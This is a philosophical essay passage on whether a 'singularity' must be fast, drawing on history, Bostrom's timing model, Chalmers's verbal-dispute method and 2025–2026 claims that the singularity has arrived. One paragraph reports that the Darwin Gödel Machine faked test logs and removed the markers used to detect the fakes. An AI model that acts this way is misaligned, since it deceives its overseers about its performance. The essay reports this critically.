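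A reversible change would make a fairer test. Researchers could raise volunteers' set-points for six months, then return them to normal, and ask the volunteers what they thought of the change before, during and after it. They could also ask friends whether the volunteers had still noticed when someone was upset, and check whether the volunteers had kept their promises and avoided danger. If the volunteers still preferred the higher setting after their old moods had returned, craving would be a less likely explanation. Genetic changes would be harder to test, because some can't be undone and, as Pearce acknowledges, controlled trials in long-lived people would take decades.

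This test wouldn't work for a state so unfamiliar that nobody could remember it properly afterwards. Researchers might reach such a state by small steps, with volunteers at each step comparing it with the one before. The volunteers at every step could approve of the latest change. But the last volunteers might no longer share the first ones' idea of a good life, and someone who hadn't yet begun would have to decide whether their approval was a reason to follow them.

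## Whether speed is part of what a singularity is

People might reach an unfamiliar state of mind by small steps over many generations or through a single operation, and the state would be equally strange to us either way. Agelessness, superhuman minds and a society run by machines could also arrive quickly or slowly. Anyone who calls one of these changes a "singularity" therefore has to decide whether it would still count if it arrived slowly.

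### Four combinations of pace and depth

History has examples of every combination of pace and depth.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | DVDs replace videotapes, 1997–2006 | The Crow lose the buffalo and their wars, in about twenty years |
| Slow | The table fork spreads from Italy to England, in about seven hundred years | Farming replaces hunting and gathering, over thousands of years |

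American shops began selling DVD players in 1997, and by 2006 more homes had one than had a video recorder, but people still watched films on the sofa as before. The fork took far longer to reach ordinary English tables, and it also changed daily life little beyond keeping people's fingers clean.

Farming was just as slow but changed nearly everything. People in the Middle East were growing wild cereals more than 11,000 years ago. Farming later spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year and reached Britain around 4000 BC. A farmer who lived to fifty would have seen the frontier move about fifty kilometres. Farming made people's lives depend on things that hunters had never had, such as inherited fields, stored grain that needed defending and, eventually, kings who taxed the grain. The Crow lost their way of life much faster, and Plenty Coups lived both before and after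 the change.

The atomic bomb is harder to classify. The first test came in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, and war between great powers has been different ever since. But in most of the world people went on farming, marrying and praying as before.

Whether a change counts as fast also depends on what it is compared with. Farming spread slowly compared with a human life, but quickly compared with the extremely slow growth of the hunters' economy, which is why Hanson can count farming as a singularity. An average speed can hide local differences, since a band of hunters could lose its land to farmers within a few years.

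Hardly anyone would call the DVD a singularity, so rapid change isn't enough when it affects so little. Farming is the harder case, because it raises the question of whether speed is necessary.

### Ten years or a thousand

Two possible histories start in 2026 and lead to the same world. In that world nobody ages, the binding decisions are made by machines far more intelligent than people, and people live for purposes that nobody today could explain. One history gets there in ten years and the other in a thousand. By 5000, the two worlds differ only in what people remember and what their history books record.

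Suppose that some measure of technology rises a thousandfold in two histories, one lasting ten years and the other a thousand. It doubles every year in the ten-year history but grows by only 0.7% a year in the thousand-year one, more slowly than income per person grew in the twentieth century.

Someone who says that only the ten-year history contains a singularity has to accept some odd consequences. A visitor to the year 5000 couldn't tell from how people lived whether there had been a singularity, and would also need to know how quickly the change had happened. There must be a cut-off somewhere between ten years and a thousand, and it is hard to see what would justify putting it at fifty rather than two hundred. A treaty that stretched the change over a thousand years would have prevented the singularity, even though the resulting world would be the same.

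Someone who says that both histories contain a singularity must instead accept that a singularity could happen without anyone noticing and without having a date. If any sufficiently deep change counts, farming was a singularity, and she can exclude it only by naming the change she means, such as the arrival of superhuman minds. She also learns very little from the claim that the singularity has begun, because a thousand-year change might have begun with the steam engine.

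Writers disagree about whether a singularity has to be fast. Vinge accepted a gradual takeoff, while Kurzweil's definition requires rapid change. Max More wanted a "historically brief" transition, but even a thousand years could count as brief, since it is about a third of 1% of the time our species has existed.

### A century of change in a decade

The best argument for requiring speed is the effect of fast change on people and institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if everything from 1925 to 2025 had taken place in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, with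 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that he and the others would have taken a much riskier course if they had had even as little as 24 hours to decide.

If people's thoughts had sped up equally, the same events would have happened sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people mostly don't. They compare this to living through the actual century but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would lag as well. The American drug regulator has to announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If technology were moving ten times as fast, ten months' worth of progress would happen during a month's delay.

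MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is likely, because AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions in time, not that fast progress would be worse overall. In the thousand-year history, forty generations could each adjust their laws, schools and customs a little. The ten-year history would leave time for two or three elections, and a student who started medical school in 2026 might find her training obsolete before she finished it.

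These are good reasons to care about speed, but they don't show that it belongs in the definition. Death isn't quick by definition, even though it matters a great deal to a patient whether a disease kills her in a week or in thirty years. Some words do imply a speed. A log releases about the same energy whether it rots over decades or burns in an hour, but we call only the burning a fire. "Intelligence explosion" also implies a speed, while "superintelligence" doesn't. The harm that rapid change could cause doesn't show whether "singularity" does.

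A defender of speed might answer, probably correctly, that the two histories would never lead to the same world, because people in a hurry make lasting mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many decisions that would be hard to reverse, including who controls the most powerful systems and how countries divide resources in space. But speed then helps to cause the outcome, and someone who holds the substance view can still judge each outcome by what it contains.

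A better argument starts from the experience of living through a break in history. The Crow woman who said she was trying to live a life she did not understand had grown up with ideas that no longer applied. In the thousand-year history, the old ideas would also disappear, but perhaps nobody would be in her position, because each generation would learn ideas that mostly fitted its own world. If a singularity is something that people live through, the change has to happen within a lifetime.

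This makes speed part of the definition, and it is a reasonable way to use the word. But the required speed then depends on how long people live. If people stopped ageing at the start of the thousand-year history and kept a healthy young adult's risk of death, roughly half of them would live to see the end of it, so the slow history would contain a singularity by the lifetime test. Those people would also have centuries to get used to the changes, which suggests that what matters is the time people need to adapt, not how long they live.

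### Living to see it

People alive today have a further reason to care about timing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone a healthy twenty-year-old's risk of death, which would mean about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone. Launching it still increases people's remaining life expectancy, compared with never doing so, if

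(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the end of ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to one in three.

Waiting may be better than either choice, because safety research could lower the risk. In many versions of his model, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He counts only the interests of people alive now. If future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely, as he argued in 2003. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

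At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year history. In the thousand-year history, everyone now living would die before the end, unless treatments for ageing came early. A woman of 50 might say that a singularity in 3026 would be worth nothing to her. She may be right, but it would still be a singularity, just as a cure is still a cure if it comes too late for one patient.

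Her interest is also in an early change rather than a fast one. She would gain just as much from a change that began in 1800 and ended gradually in 2036, so Bostrom's argument gives her no reason to make speed part of the definition.

### Banning the word

Much of this disagreement may be about how to use a word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out, starting with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two senses of "going round". He goes round it in the sense of being north of it, then east, south and west, but not in the sense of being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left.

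Chalmers turns this into a method for disputes in which nobody can give a neat definition:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

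Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he held the knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they agree about its size and orbit and disagree only about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for very basic concepts, such as "good", since a language might have no other words for stating a moral disagreement. "Singularity" isn't that basic, because people have defined it many times in other words.

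Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with a separate term for each meaning. Here we could use "deep change" for a change of the required depth at any speed, and "sudden deep change" for one that happens within a lifetime. People on both sides should then agree that the thousand-year history contains a deep change but not a sudden one. If they have no other disagreement, their dispute about the singularity was verbal. They might still disagree about policy, such as whether governments should prepare for deep change or only for sudden deep change.

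Conversely, people can accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, which Chalmers calls *verbal agreement*. Their agreement may disappear when they explain what they mean.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started. He admitted that robots weren't yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that the essay was more careful than a remark Altman made on a podcast a year later. In the essay, Altman described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

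Experimental systems of that sort already existed. Later that month Fortune (2025) reported on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI that modified its own code. When its researchers tried to stop it from faking test logs, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. An AI that changes its own code can therefore raise its score without improving in the way its researchers want.

On 25 July 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said that we were now in the singularity. Journalists explained the word in different ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it by a mechanism, as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defined it by an outcome, as AI that surpasses humans. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined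 it by pace, as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement.

Shivam argues that the word "singularity" has a very specific and very old meaning that Altman and others have departed from. This is doubtful, since Sandberg found nine meanings and Vinge himself described the essence of the singularity in two ways. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained more fairly, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined what they meant.

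The last two columns of the table are therefore interpretations of the speakers' remarks. Other reports quoted in the table include Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

| Speaker | Words | Source | Probable meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." | Altman | A gradual but irreversible process has begun | Could people still stop or reverse it? |
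| Altman, July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Quiroz-Gutierrez | The same process is well under way | How much of AI research does AI do? |
| Elon Musk, summer 2026 | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." | Axios | AI surpasses people at many tasks | How does AI compare with the best people, task by task? |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, May 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Shivam | The early stages have begun, but the main event is still to come | Can AI match people in every kind of thinking? |
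| Stuart Russell, AI researcher, July 2026 | Neither he nor Altman really believes it has arrived (paraphrase) | Shivam | AI does much of the work of improving AI | How much of AI research does AI do? |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist, July 2026 | "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." | Shivam | Machines take over research, and people can't keep up | Do people still direct the research? |
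| Nick Bostrom, summer 2026 | "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement | The Week | AI improves itself by a process that people can't reverse | Can AI keep learning from experience? |
| Gary Marcus, summer 2026 | "we just are not actually there yet" | The Week | Abundance, or growth beyond human control | Can people still switch it off? |

Kahn reports that in August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". By Stripe's own figures, its service for setting up companies had more than doubled its incorporations, and the typical business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. These figures are good evidence that people are starting some kinds of business faster,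 but they don't help much in judging whether life has changed in kind.

In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. According to Kahn, Clark quoted Vinge as saying it is the moment when AI makes science move so fast that people struggle to keep up. That definition makes speed essential, but Vinge had called extremely fast progress only a plausible side effect of superhuman minds. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". This phrase is also about speed, but it refers to a curve that people can check.

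### Disputes that survive the ban

Altman and Russell differ mainly over whether to call a process a singularity when it starts or when it has gone much further. According to Shivam, Russell noted that Altman himself expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Both men apparently believe that AI already helps with this research and may soon do much more of it. Hassabis, who called the progress of current AI agents a dress rehearsal, seems to hold a similar view.

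Altman and Musk may agree only in their wording, since either could be right while the other was wrong. Musk's reason was that AI is superhuman at many things. Chess programs have been superhuman for more than 25 years, so "many things" would have to include something more important than chess. Altman was describing a transformation he expected to spread gradually through ordinary life.

Yampolskiy has a mixed definition of a singularity: progress must be very fast, and machines must have taken over science and engineering. He told Popular Science that once they do, "the progress is so quick, you can't keep up". He added that even experts in his own field no longer know the state of the art, so he already sees the pace he associates with a singularity, at least in AI research. Because he doesn't think pace is enough, he could accept much of the evidence for Altman's claim and still reject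 the claim.

Some disagreements remain after the ban, including how much of AI research AI can do without people. Shivam describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available, while the agents closed 97%. This is strong evidence that AI can carry out research, but weak evidence that it can decide what to investigate, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic said that large gaps remained in a model's judgement about goals.

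People also disagree about whether progress is accelerating without limit. Shivam cites the time between releases of Anthropic's leading models, which fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73. If each gap had continued to be about two-fifths of the previous one, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the average gap in 2026 was about 60 days. Release dates are also a poor measure of capability, because a company can give a small improvement a new version number.

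Another factual question is whether AI can keep learning after training. The Week reports that Bostrom compared working with current systems to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives a similar reason for answering no: AI can't yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Researchers could test this by giving a model months of varied work and checking whether it improves at tasks nobody trained it for, without forgetting what it knew.

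The dispute about control is partly factual and partly verbal. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, told Business Insider that the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Chalmers's method allows us to ban the word "control" too and describe the facts without it. No one at OpenAI chose the attack, and OpenAI could still shut the models down. Barrat and Jackson might accept both statements, in which case they disagree only about how much the word "control" covers. Whether people could shut down a more capable successor is a factual question, and it matters far more than how we use the word.

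Finally, people disagree about what will happen next. Altman expects the transformation to be hugely positive. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that things will clearly go badly by default. Both could call the coming change a singularity, so their disagreement doesn't depend on the word. Marcus doubts that later generations will ever call a single moment the singularity, and says that if there is such a moment, it won't come this decade. We can't test that forecast until someone specifies which event would count as the singularity.

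Disputes are clearest when people agree on a test beforehand, because they then know what they disagree about. In August, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* on two South African experts who agreed on the test but not on whether it had been met.

### What depends on the definition

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the natural response to discovering that a dispute is merely verbal is to declare it over. Chalmers warns that this can be too hasty, because some words have practical consequences. For example, if a community decides that an act counts as torture, its attitude to the act may change even though nobody has learned anything about it.

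How "singularity" is defined has consequences of this kind. In July more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case they were needed. If a singularity is by definition fast, slowing the change enough would prevent one. If it is a change in what life becomes, slowing down might only postpone it, or might give people time to choose a different outcome. Someone who watches only for a sudden leap could miss the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Caring only about the final outcome, though, could lead someone to neglect the people who lose their livelihoods along the way.

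Believing that the singularity has a date can also affect how people behave. In 2002, as More and Kurzweil record, More warned that the singularity might become a kind of salvation. He thought the danger was greatest when people believed that it would come at a specific time and as the inevitable result of other people's work. Such people, whom he called "Passive Singularitarians", might then feel no responsibility for the future. He already knew of people who hoped for very long lives but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. Vinge seemed to him dangerously close to promising a "Future Rapture", like the sudden salvation that some Christians expect, when he talked of throwing away all the old rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye.

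Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity but suggested that people might long for salvation in order to anticipate the singularity. In that case, religions would have hijacked the idea of a singularity rather than the reverse. This is hard to believe, because the longing is thousands of years older than any technology that could satisfy it, and a future event can't have caused it.

IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* makes the comparison more harshly, noting that people have called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". It argues that believers predict enormous advances within a period conveniently short enough to save them. Someone obsessed with her own death would take little comfort from a conscious computer 400 years from now. This may help explain why speed has become so closely associated with the word "singularity".

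But having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false, and there is some evidence against the charge. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined dated predictions about human-level AI and found no sign that people tended to place its arrival just before the end of their own lives. More's best guess in 2002 was the middle of the century, when he would be in his eighties or nineties, and he hoped he was being too pessimistic.

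Believing in a date also doesn't have to make people passive. Someone who expects ageing to end in 2032 has an unusually good reason to exercise until then, because if she died in 2031 she would lose centuries of life instead of decades. More's complaint was that some of the people with the most to gain from staying healthy were behaving as if the predicted advances would save them anyway.
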